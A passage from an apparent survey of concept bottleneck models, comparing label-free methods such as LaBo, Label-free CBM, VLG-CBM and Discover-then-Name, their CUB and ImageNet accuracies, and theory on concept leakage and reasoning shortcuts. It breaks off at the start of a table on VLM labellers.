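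The concept values are CLIP's similarity scores between each image and each phrase, so obtaining them requires no training. LaBo trains only the weights that connect phrases to classes, and it gives each phrase a higher starting weight for the class it was written about. These starting weights help most when there are few training images. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear probe on CLIP's features. With all the training images, the probe reached 87.4% and LaBo 85.7%.

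With that much data, the choice of phrases hardly affected accuracy. Phrases picked at random from GPT-3's output gave 85.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, phrases from the smallest version of GPT-3 worked as well as those from the largest. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the phrases describe what is in the images. For example, one of the three phrases with the most weight for the Arctic tern was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which a photograph can't show.

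LaBo needs CLIP as its image encoder. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use CLIP to teach concepts to another network, such as one already trained to classify birds. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For CUB they used only the first question. Five filters then shorten the list:

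1. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters.
2. Delete phrases too similar to a class name.
3. Delete phrases too similar to another phrase on the list.
4. Delete phrases to which CLIP gives low scores even on the five best-matching training images.
5. After training the concept layer, delete concepts that it failed to learn.

For CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, the filters reduced 177 phrases to 142. They removed "a cat" because it names a class and "4 wheels" because it duplicates "four wheels". The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that are absent from the images. It tests whether CLIP responds strongly to a phrase. CLIP responds weakly to images this small, so the filter also removed "legs" and "long legs", even though the dataset contains many horses and deer.

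The next step trains the concept layer, a matrix W_c that turns the network's features into one value per concept. For concept j, let Pⱼ be the list of CLIP's scores for all training images and qⱼ the list of values from the new layer. Training minimises

- L(W_c) = − Σⱼ (q̄ⱼ³ · P̄ⱼ³) / (‖q̄ⱼ³‖ ‖P̄ⱼ³‖)

The bars mean that each list is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each entry is then cubed. Each term is the cosine similarity between the two cubed lists, so the layer learns to give high values to the images that CLIP scores highly. Cubing gives the extreme images most of the influence. An image two standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 2³ × 2³ = 64 to the numerator, while an image one standard deviation above in both adds 1.

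Finally, with W_c frozen, Oikarinen and colleagues train a sparse linear classifier with weights W_F and offsets b on the concept values z(x):

- minimise Σᵢ Ly(W_F z(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λR(W_F)

Ly is again the classification loss, and R penalises large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero. λ is set so that each class keeps between 25 and 35 non-zero weights. The class labels are the only labels made by people.

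Accuracy was 74.3% on CUB with 211 concepts, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and 72.0% on ImageNet with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1%. With ConceptNet instead of GPT-3 as the source of concepts, accuracy on CUB was only 2.2%, because ConceptNet has no useful entries for bird names like "groove-billed ani". On the other datasets, accuracy with the two sources differed by no more than two percentage points.

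The explanations are less stable than the accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 generate the ImageNet concepts again, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, but the new model could give different concepts and weights for the same image. Both sets seemed relevant, so neither explanation is obviously wrong, but a user would see only one.

### Yes-or-no labels from an object detector

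Each CLIP score applies to a whole image and has no natural cutoff between present and absent concepts. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces these scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase. GPT-3 again writes a list of concepts for each class. For each training image, the detector receives the list for that image's class and returns boxes, each with a confidence score. A concept is labelled present if any of its boxes scores above a threshold T, and absent otherwise. Concepts never labelled present are dropped from the vocabulary, including many non-visual phrases like "loud music".

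These labels make it possible to train the concept layer as an ordinary set of yes-or-no classifiers. During training, Srivastava and colleagues also sometimes crop an image to one of its boxes and label the crop with that box's concept alone. The last step is to train a sparse linear classifier, as in Label-free CBM, but with only about five non-zero weights per class. The model reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB.

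### Where errors enter: the example of "yellow belly"

Suppose "yellow belly" is a candidate concept for the birds in CUB. The steps below are those of the two methods, but the mistakes are illustrative.

In the label-free pipeline, GPT-3 lists each species' features from its name, without seeing a photograph. It may leave out the yellow belly of an obscure species or attribute one to a species that lacks it. A filter may then delete "yellow belly" for being too similar to a class name, because CUB includes the yellow-bellied flycatcher. Otherwise, CLIP scores the phrase against every photograph. A bird with a yellow head, or a grey bird among yellow flowers, may get a higher score than a yellow-bellied bird in shadow. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, including the mistakes. The last filter can't detect the mistakes because it compares the layer's values with CLIP's scores,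 not with human judgements of the photographs. The model's explanation for its answer may therefore include "yellow belly" when the bird's belly is white.

In the detector pipeline, GPT-3's lists also determine which photographs the detector checks for each concept. Suppose the list for the American goldfinch contains "yellow belly" while the list for the yellow warbler has "bright yellow plumage". The detector then looks for yellow bellies on goldfinches but not on warblers, so every warbler is labelled as not having one. For goldfinches, the detector can improve on CUB's class-level labels by marking the belly as absent when the bird has its back to the camera, but it may also draw a box around a yellow throat. Raising the threshold T removes more of these false boxes but also rejects more real bellies that are pale or partly hidden. Cropping can add another error if the box covers most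 of the bird, because the crop then also shows the black wings, but its label marks only the yellow belly as present.

The unchecked warblers are the more serious problem, because such errors depend on the species. If a concept appears on only one species' list, its label can be positive only for that species, and a unit trained on it nearly becomes a detector for that species. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) confirmed that this happens on CUB, where VLG-CBM worked about as well when its concepts were random words. When they had the detector check every concept on every image, accuracy dropped to 69.1% with about five concepts contributing to each decision. They estimate that checking ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

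### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

All of these methods begin with a list of words and rely on the network being able to detect what the words describe. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find what the network detects, then names it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's features as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, using only a few directions for each input. Because so few are active at a time, each direction often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as stripes or fog.

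The training objective has one term for each of these aims. For features a, rebuilt features â and a list h of how strongly each direction is active, it is

- minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|

Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CLIP's features for a large set of web images, without any labels. They named each direction after the word whose CLIP text embedding was closest to it, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. The activations h serve as concept values, and a new task requires training only a sparse linear classifier. They could therefore use the same concepts for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of scenes.

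Naming is the weak point of this method. A direction that responds to yellow bellies can only be given a one-word name, such as "yellow" or "belly". Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most activated a direction had something in common and whether its name described it. People found the images less consistent when the direction was further from its closest word. Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to produce better names.

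De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a network that has already learned the task, so the concepts come from what the network learned for that task. For each direction, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and ask for a short description that isn't a class name. They treat this description as a hypothesis about what the direction represents, and merge near-identical descriptions into one concept.

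GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. Up to 500 activate the direction, and an equal number do not. Half of the second group are chosen at random and half for their resemblance to the first group. To save money, GPT-4.1 labels the images in grids of 25, which is slightly less accurate than labelling them one at a time. A new concept layer is trained on these labels, ignoring images that have no label for a given concept, and a sparse linear classifier completes the model. The final concept units therefore learn to match the descriptions as GPT-4.1 applied them, even where the original direction represented something slightly different.

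With about five concepts contributing to each decision, the model reached 73.7% on CUB, against 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet the figures were 72.2% and 76.2%, and on a set of skin lesion images 72.8% and 79.4%. De Santis and colleagues also tested how well the concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels for new images. The AUC on CUB was 90%, compared with 62% for a VLG-CBM trained and tested on labels from the object detector. They point out that neither set of labels is ground truth, so the scores show only that GPT-4.1's labels are consistent enough to learn.

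Naming the concepts can still introduce mistakes. In the skin lesion model, some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly changed its appearance and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

### Captions in place of a vocabulary

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no fixed vocabulary. A VLM from the Qwen3-VL family is prompted to describe each image's visible attributes, such as colour, shape and texture, and writes several descriptions, usually five. A program replaces the names of classes and broader groups with neutral words like "the object". RoBERTa, an older language model, then learns to predict the class from the text alone, and its predictions are averaged across each image's descriptions. The VLM is not trained further.

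Cagliyan and colleagues identify concepts only in the last step. For each class, they delete phrases from the descriptions of correctly classified training images and measure how much the score for the right class falls. They then group similar phrases and rank the groups by their total effect. A user can intervene by editing the text. In a test on the 20 bird species that the model misclassified most often, adding the top-ranked phrase for the correct species to each description raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the phrases influence the prediction, but each phrase was chosen using the correct answer and did not have to be true of the photograph.

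Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage because the classifier receives no image features. This rules out hidden information in numerical scores, but not every shortcut. A VLM that recognises a species could describe its typical plumage even where the photograph doesn't show it, and removing the species' name wouldn't prevent this. The design also replaces the linear predictor with another deep network, so users can read the descriptions but can't add up each concept's contribution to the classification.

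The model reached 76.9% on CUB and 96.4% on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower it reached 84.2%, well below the 94% to 99% that Cagliyan and colleagues list for several models with image-based concepts.

### Published accuracies

CBM-Suite, presented in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), has the highest published figure for CUB among these methods. It builds on Label-free CBM and uses concepts written by GPT-3 and target scores from a VLM, but changes the training in two ways. It adds nonlinearity to the concept layer, because a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier amounts to a single linear classifier on the image features. The final classifier is also trained partly to imitate a linear probe, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% in a test on 100 ImageNet classes. The probe itself reached 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues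 caution that this imitation may also bring in class information that isn't part of the concepts.

The table lists results on CUB. The last column gives the accuracy of a model with the same image encoder but no bottleneck, where the same paper reports it.

| Method | Reported by | Year | Concepts | Image encoder | CUB accuracy | Without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 2022 | 112, labelled by people | ResNet-18 | 58.8% | 61.2% |
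| LaBo | Yang and colleagues | 2022 | 10,000 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Label-free CBM | Oikarinen and colleagues | 2023 | 211 | ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| VLG-CBM | Srivastava and colleagues | 2024 | About 5 used per species | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | – |
| Discover-then-Name, repeated on CUB | De Santis and colleagues | 2026 | About 5 used per decision | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | – |
| Sparse autoencoder with GPT-4.1 labels | De Santis and colleagues | 2026 | 278, about 5 used per decision | ResNet-18 | 73.7% | 76.7% |
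| Caption Bottleneck Model | Cagliyan and colleagues | 2026 | No fixed list | Qwen3-VL | 76.9% | – |
| CBM-Suite | Tapli and colleagues | 2026 | 370 | ResNet-18 or Perception Encoder | 86.7% | – |

The rows do not rank the methods. Where the last column has a figure, adding the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 points, whether the model had 112 concepts or 10,000 and whether people or models had labelled them. Most of the difference in accuracy between those rows existed before the bottleneck was added. For example, Label-free CBM appears to beat Post-hoc CBM by more than 15 points. Both papers took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same online collection, but the Post-hoc CBM paper reported its accuracy as 61.2% and the Label-free CBM paper as 76.7%, a difference as large as the apparent improvement.

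The image encoder also seems to explain CBM-Suite's 86.7% accuracy on CUB. The paper lists the encoder for CUB as ResNet-18 in its main text but as Perception Encoder, a much stronger and more recent model, in its supplement. Perception Encoder is more likely, because 86.7% is ten points above what the other papers obtained from a ResNet-18 with no bottleneck. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues found that replacing an older ResNet with Perception Encoder added 6 to 8 points, depending on which VLM supplied the concept scores. With the encoder held fixed, the best and worst VLMs differed by 2.6 to 5.3 points.

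The number of concepts a model may use for each class also matters. LaBo's classifier can use all 10,000 phrases for every species. Label-free CBM normally uses around 30 concepts per class, and when Srivastava and colleagues limited it to five, its accuracy on CUB fell to 53.5%. Reported accuracies can also come from different sets of images. Later papers often quote 81.0% for LaBo, which is its accuracy on the images used to tune the model, while its accuracy on the test images was 81.9%. Cagliyan and colleagues list 66.8% for LaBo and 58.6% for Label-free CBM with other encoders, and say that such comparisons have limited value.

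Results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they depend on older image encoders and, in several cases, on vocabularies written by GPT-3. Newer methods have outperformed them even on the same benchmarks. For instance, *Concepts from Representations* reports a statistically significant improvement over LaBo across the 11 datasets used in the LaBo paper.

### The case for doing without annotators

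The developers of these methods argue first that they work on datasets too large to label by hand. Label-free CBM was, as far as its developers know, the first CBM to work on the whole of ImageNet. Labelling its 4,505 concepts by hand for all 1.28 million training images would have taken almost six billion judgements. Oikarinen and colleagues needed at most 20 hours on one graphics processor for each of their datasets. After examining some of the finished ImageNet model's errors, they also changed ten of the 4.5 million weights in its final layer by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

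Labels from models are also cheap. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 cents per class for GPT-3's sentences. De Santis and colleagues paid 16 cents per concept, which covered its name and about 1,000 labels. Their total was roughly $44 for CUB and $420 for ImageNet. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues paid crowd workers up to four cents for a single label.

The developers can point to the small accuracy gaps in the table and to LaBo's advantage when training images are scarce. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability "may be less at odds than previously believed". De Santis and colleagues argue for discovering concepts instead of specifying them. They reason that models now match or exceed human experts at some tasks, so a list written by people may omit what the model has learned. They cite a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to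 grandmasters.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP dependable for everyday concepts such as "red" or "thorns" but less so for specialised ones such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma. *Concepts Worth Having* warns that labels from VLMs can produce lower-quality concepts and so less interpretable models. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using their method for small datasets that require specialist knowledge and already have concept labels, such as medical ones. For these they recommend the original CBM or Post-hoc CBM, which can use the labels. Even where no labels exist, they think automatically generated vocabularies may miss important concepts and would perhaps work best in collaboration with a human expert.

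## What theory says about concept labels

A bottleneck improved accuracy on knee x-rays and reduced it on birds. Koh and colleagues calculated a bottleneck's effect in a simplified case to understand when it should help. Later theory mostly concerns a different problem, that a model can give the right answers while its concept units represent something other than the concepts they are named after.

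### When concept labels reduce error

In the simplified case, the input x is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance σX². The k concepts c and the answer y are weighted sums with random noise added:

- c = xB + ε₁
- y = cb + ε₂

The models have to estimate the weights B and b. The noise ε₁ has variance σC² in each concept, and ε₂ has variance σY². To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues assume that b and the columns of B all have length 1, and that the columns of B are at right angles to each other, which is possible only if k is no larger than d.

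An independent bottleneck fits one linear regression from x to c and another from c to y. The standard model fits a single regression from x to y. Neither can predict the noise, so Koh and colleagues compare excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from x. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

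- ((k/d)·σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²)

The standard model estimates d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σY² + σC²)/n. In the bottleneck, the encoder learns from concept labels, which contain only the concept noise, and contributes about dσC²/n to the excess error. The remaining noise in the answers affects only the predictor's k weights and adds at most kσY²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the standard model's gives the bound.

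When σY² is 1, a few precise concepts give (0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.18, so the bottleneck has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. Many noisy concepts give (0.8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.9, so the bottleneck's guaranteed advantage is small. These two cases differ in both the number of concepts and their noise, so the table adds the other two combinations.

| | σC² = 0.1 | σC² = 1 |
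|---|---|---|
| k/d = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| k/d = 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The figures are upper limits. The exact ratio also depends on σX². With σX² = 1, it is 0.17 for few precise concepts and 0.70 for many noisy ones. Because k can't exceed d, the bound never exceeds 1, so in this setting concept labels never make a model worse in the long run.

That conclusion does not account for the cost of the labels. If the same money bought twice as many examples for the standard model, its excess error would halve and all the ratios would double. A model with few precise concepts would still have much lower excess error than the standard model, but one with many noisy concepts would have more, with a ratio of 1.4 when σX² = 1. Koh and colleagues point out that in medicine a new example may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already reading an x-ray can add concept labels at little extra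 cost.

The result also assumes that the concepts are complete. If y depends on some part of x that no concept captures, more data will reduce the standard model's excess error to zero but not the bottleneck's.

The noise σC² is the part of the true concept that the input doesn't reveal. It differs from labelling mistakes because the answer depends on it. If σX² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, and annotators add random errors with a variance of 0.5, the independent model's predictor learns weights that are only 1.1/1.6, or 69%, of the right size, however many examples it has. A sequential model avoids this bias because it fits the predictor to the encoder's output, where random errors average out.

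Systematic errors don't average out in either model. If a labeller scores "yellow belly" by the amount of yellow anywhere in the photograph, more data only makes the encoder better at measuring yellow.

Both models in the analysis learn from scratch. A pretrained encoder has already done most of that learning, so concept labels can save less of it. CLIP's embeddings also usually have 512 or 768 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 10,000 phrases violates the condition that k is no larger than d.

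### How a concept score carries extra information

A concept unit usually outputs a score, which can carry more information than whether the concept is present. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez consider a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But the encoder might give "fur" a score of 0.6 for a photograph of a cat and 0.7 for one of a dog. Both scores correctly round to "yes", yet a predictor that calculates 20 × (score − 0.65) can tell the animals apart, because it gets −1 for the cat and +1 for the dog.

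Joint training rewards this. The usual log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If both photographs scored 0.65, the concept loss would total 0.862, and the class loss would total 1.386 because identical scores would leave each class with a probability of 0.5. Moving the scores to 0.6 and 0.7 raises the concept loss to 0.868 and lowers the class loss to 0.627. The concept loss would need a weight λ of about 128 to cancel the gain, whereas Koh and colleagues used 1 and 0.01. Pushing both scores towards 1 doesn't remove the problem, since a predictor with larger weights can separate 0.98 from 0.99.

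*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues against trying to eliminate all leakage, defines two forms of it with mutual information. This quantity, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept Ĉᵢ tells more about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does:

- I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Cats and dogs both have fur, so the true value of "fur" carries 0 bits about the species. If a model's "fur" score is always 0.6 for cats and 0.7 for dogs, it leaks information about the species. With equal numbers of each animal, the score carries 1 bit, enough to identify the species every time. In inter-concept leakage, a unit carries more information about another concept than the true values of the two concepts share. A residual path like the one in Post-hoc CBM can carry both kinds of leaked information.

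### Leakage without joint training

Training the encoder without class labels doesn't always prevent leakage, although Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that it would if the class loss were the cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder on handwritten digits other than 4 and 5, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to decide from its two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values would allow only 50% accuracy, but the predictor reached 69%.

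A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for that concept. The scores therefore preserve part of the layout of the data, including differences unrelated to the concept. In this experiment, the scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the digits varied. Position along that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions that keeps some of its structure.

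This finding matters for CBMs built on CLIP's similarity scores. Their encoders never see the class labels either, but their predictors learn from these continuous scores. Human concept labels start out as yes or no, which leaves no room for such differences, and a developer can train the predictor directly on them, as independent training does.

The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task with two input features and three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model using its own predicted concepts reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network without concepts. Adding a sigmoid function, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, reduced the sequential model's accuracy to 89.5%. High accuracy in a CBM is therefore poor evidence that its concepts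 are relevant to the task.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label was positive if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of the concepts. The third concept affects the label only when those two disagree, which happens half the time, so the two true values allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 87.5%. The model reached over 90% accuracy and an AUC of 99.9%. Each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 75%, whereas a unit containing only its own concept would score 50%.

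In repeated runs, a spare unit added for whatever was missing did not reliably learn the third concept and sometimes picked up parts of the other two. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated didn't prevent leakage either, since two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. Even with labels for all three concepts, each unit predicted the other two with AUCs of about 65%.

Havasi and colleagues also name an insufficient set of concepts and insufficiently expressive concept predictors as causes of the problem. They found that training the label predictor on concept probabilities improves the final answers but corrupts the concept predictions, which makes interventions less effective.

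*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains leakage using a more general theory of representations. In that theory, a unit is a sufficient representation of a concept if it keeps all the information the input contains about the concept, and a minimal one if it keeps no other information. Training a unit to match concept labels pushes it towards sufficiency, but the usual concept loss doesn't make it minimal, and more accurate labels wouldn't change that.

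### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the cat and dog example shows, so researchers have turned to information-theoretic measures. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate how much information concept representations contain beyond the specified concepts. They tested their measure on synthetic data with controlled leakage, and it followed the expected trends. The number of input features and the number of concepts both strongly affected leakage. The measure relies on a trained classifier, and the choice of classifier affected how stable the results were. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Makonnen and colleagues left tests on real datasets to future work.

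Skirzyński and colleagues applied two other published measures to four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage is the average amount, across all pairs of concepts, by which the information shared by the two predictions exceeds the information shared by the two true values. Both are zero if the predictions carry nothing beyond the concept values.

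| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model uses several numbers per concept, so it has more room for extra information than an ordinary CBM. The energy-based model appears nearly free of leakage only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the predictor uses the concepts. The figures come from a single training run per design, so small differences between them mean little.

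### Rounding the scores to yes or no

A hard CBM rounds each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. If a cat and a dog score 0.6 and 0.7 on a concept, both scores become 1, and the predictor can no longer use that concept to tell them apart.

Rounding also makes the model less accurate. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested rounding on CUB and found that the accuracy of a standard CBM dropped substantially, while hybrid models, which can also use information outside the concepts, hardly changed. The standard model loses accuracy partly because rounding removes leaked information, as intended, but also because it removes legitimate information about confidence. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "present", while 0.49 becomes "absent".

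With enough concepts, even yes-or-no values can identify an image. Ten such values have 1,024 possible combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image of a digit fell on. The predictor again had to classify the digit as odd or even, and half the images showed odd digits.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
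|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding thus reduces the problem most reliably for short vocabularies. For vocabularies of thousands of phrases, it offers much weaker protection.

Mahinpei and colleagues would keep the scores to diagnose problems with the concepts. If the scores predict the label much better than yes-or-no values do, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and a specialist may be able to divide them into more useful ones.

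### When task labels permit the wrong concepts

Leakage adds extra information to a concept that the model has otherwise learned, but a model trained without concept labels may not learn the intended concept at all. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study identifiability, which here means whether the data ensure that a model learns the intended concepts.

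In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, a model sees two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd or even. The intended concepts are the digits. But a model can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 and still get every answer right. For a 4 and a 7, it adds 0 and 1 and correctly outputs "odd". Training on the answers alone can't distinguish this solution from the intended one. Bortolotti and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut.

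There are far more shortcuts if the model also has to learn the rule that connects concepts to answers, as most CBMs do. With the digits restricted to a small range, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

Some tasks have no shortcuts, such as giving the exact sum of two digits. If the model can already add, a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, a sum of 1 then identifies the digit 1, and so on. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM without concept labels on this task and on predicting whether the sum is odd or even. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false detections and misses. On exact sums, the model scored 0.98 for the answers and 0.99 for the concepts. On odd or even sums, it scored 0.90 for the answers but only 0.09 for the concepts.

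Their main theorem generalises this. It assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that those concepts determine the answer, and that the predictor gains nothing from hedging between two combinations of concepts that lead to different answers. Under these assumptions, if a task has no shortcuts of the simple kind, which map each combination of true concepts to one fixed combination of learned ones, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The concepts may still be in a different order or have "yes" and "no" swapped, as long as the predictor compensates for the change.

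Correct labels for every concept rule out wrong concepts directly, but they don't guarantee that the predictor learns the right rule. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the predictor can use either. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by removing from the training data all pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. They supplied concept labels, rule labels (true concepts paired with the right answer), both or neither.

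| Extra labels in training | F1 for answers, familiar kinds of pair | F1 for answers, new kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule labels | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model without extra labels can succeed on the familiar pairs by recording whether each digit is odd and subtracting the second result from the first. That method fails when the even digit comes first. Concept labels helped considerably, but the model did well on the new pairs only when it had both concept and rule labels.

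Another way to exclude shortcuts is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts, because a wrong concept that works for one task may fail on another. Processing each object in an image separately also helps, and Bortolotti and colleagues did so throughout. They tried three common methods that need no labels: making the model reconstruct its input, spreading its predictions over more concept values, and training it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. None of these, alone or combined, made the learned concepts match the true ones better, although the third stopped the model from merging different digits into one concept.

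These guarantees require correct concept labels. If a VLM supplies the labels, a model that fits them perfectly recovers the concept as the VLM applies it, including any consistent mistakes. CUB's class-level labels violate a different assumption, that the image determines the label, because they can specify wing colour even when the wings are out of view.

### Whether a person would use the same name

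Whether a concept label is correct also depends on whose concept it is. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that a representation is interpretable only to a particular person. For example, a patient may not understand an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may find essential. Annotators may also understand a familiar word differently from the person who later uses the model.

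Their test is whether a person could transfer the names of her own concepts to the model's units. They imagine that she has a knob for each property of the image, such as colour or shape, and can watch the units as she turns it. The units are aligned with her concepts if two conditions hold:

- Each unit responds to only one of her concepts. As long as that concept stays fixed, changing anything else leaves the unit unchanged.
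- As she turns the concept up, the unit's average value always rises or always falls.

A unit that records temperature in Fahrenheit is aligned with a person's concept of temperature in Celsius. A unit that mixes temperature with shape fails the first condition. A unit that depends only on temperature but assigns its values in a scrambled order meets the first condition but fails the second, because a person couldn't predict how its value would change as an object got warmer. Marconato and colleagues relax the conditions for concepts that belong together, such as the coordinates of an object's position. Two units may jointly record the position in a different coordinate system, as long as a person can follow the conversion.

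This definition leads to a different explanation of leakage. According to Marconato and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues think leakage in the example of cats and dogs comes from representing a yes-or-no concept as a continuous number. Marconato and colleagues reply that the number causes no harm if it changes only with fur. Leakage requires the unit to respond to something else that separates cats from dogs, which a unit that meets the first condition can't do. This argument depends on a person being able to change each property independently, which is easier to imagine for computer-generated shapes than for animals.

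In one example, correct labels are not enough. An encoder learns the shape and size of small figures that always appear in the centre of the picture. In testing, the figures appear near the edges, and a new predictor can partly predict their position from the units for shape and size. Position never varied in training, so the labels did not train the encoder to ignore it. Having a specialist label the same pictures could not have prevented this, but using more varied pictures might have.

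### Choosing the concepts

There are theoretical reasons both to limit a concept vocabulary and to expand it. In Koh and colleagues' formula, each additional concept raises the bound on relative error by σY²/(d(σY² + σC²)), where d is the number of input features. With d = 100, σY² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, the increase is about 0.009 per concept. But leaving out a concept that the task needs either limits accuracy or encourages leakage.

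How much a concept adds depends on the other concepts in the vocabulary. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task, adding the third concept to the first two raises the highest accuracy possible without leakage from 75% to 100%, while adding a second version of the first concept would not raise it. A long vocabulary written by a language model can contain many such near-duplicates, so its length is weak evidence of completeness.

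Tapli and colleagues propose a way to compare vocabularies before training. They turn the concept scores into probability distributions and calculate the entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few values and high when it is spread evenly. If one of four concepts has a probability of 0.97 for an image and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If all four have 0.25, it is 2 bits. Developers can use this measure to avoid training a model on a vocabulary that the VLM barely responds to. But low entropy doesn't show that the highest-scoring concept is in the image, because entropy is also low when the VLM confidently mistakes yellow flowers for a yellow belly.

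## Same concepts, different labeller

To isolate the effect of the labeller, an experiment has to keep the concept vocabulary fixed. Debole and colleagues did so in a 2026 comparison in *Machine Learning*. They rewrote the attributes already labelled in three datasets as short phrases, such as "white wing", and had vision-language models (VLMs) label the training images for those phrases. All the models therefore had the same concepts under the same names, and the researchers judged them against the datasets' own labels.

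### Three datasets and five models

On Shapes3d, the models decide whether a computer-generated scene contains a red pill-shaped object. Two of the 42 concepts, "red object" and "pill shaped object", determine the answer. On CelebA, the models predict whether a celebrity is male or female from 39 other attributes, which usually suggest the answer but don't guarantee it. On CUB, they classify birds into 200 species using 112 attributes. The training sets contain 48,000 scenes, 25,000 faces and 4,800 birds.

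| Model | Source of concept labels | Image encoder, Shapes3d and CelebA | Image encoder, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
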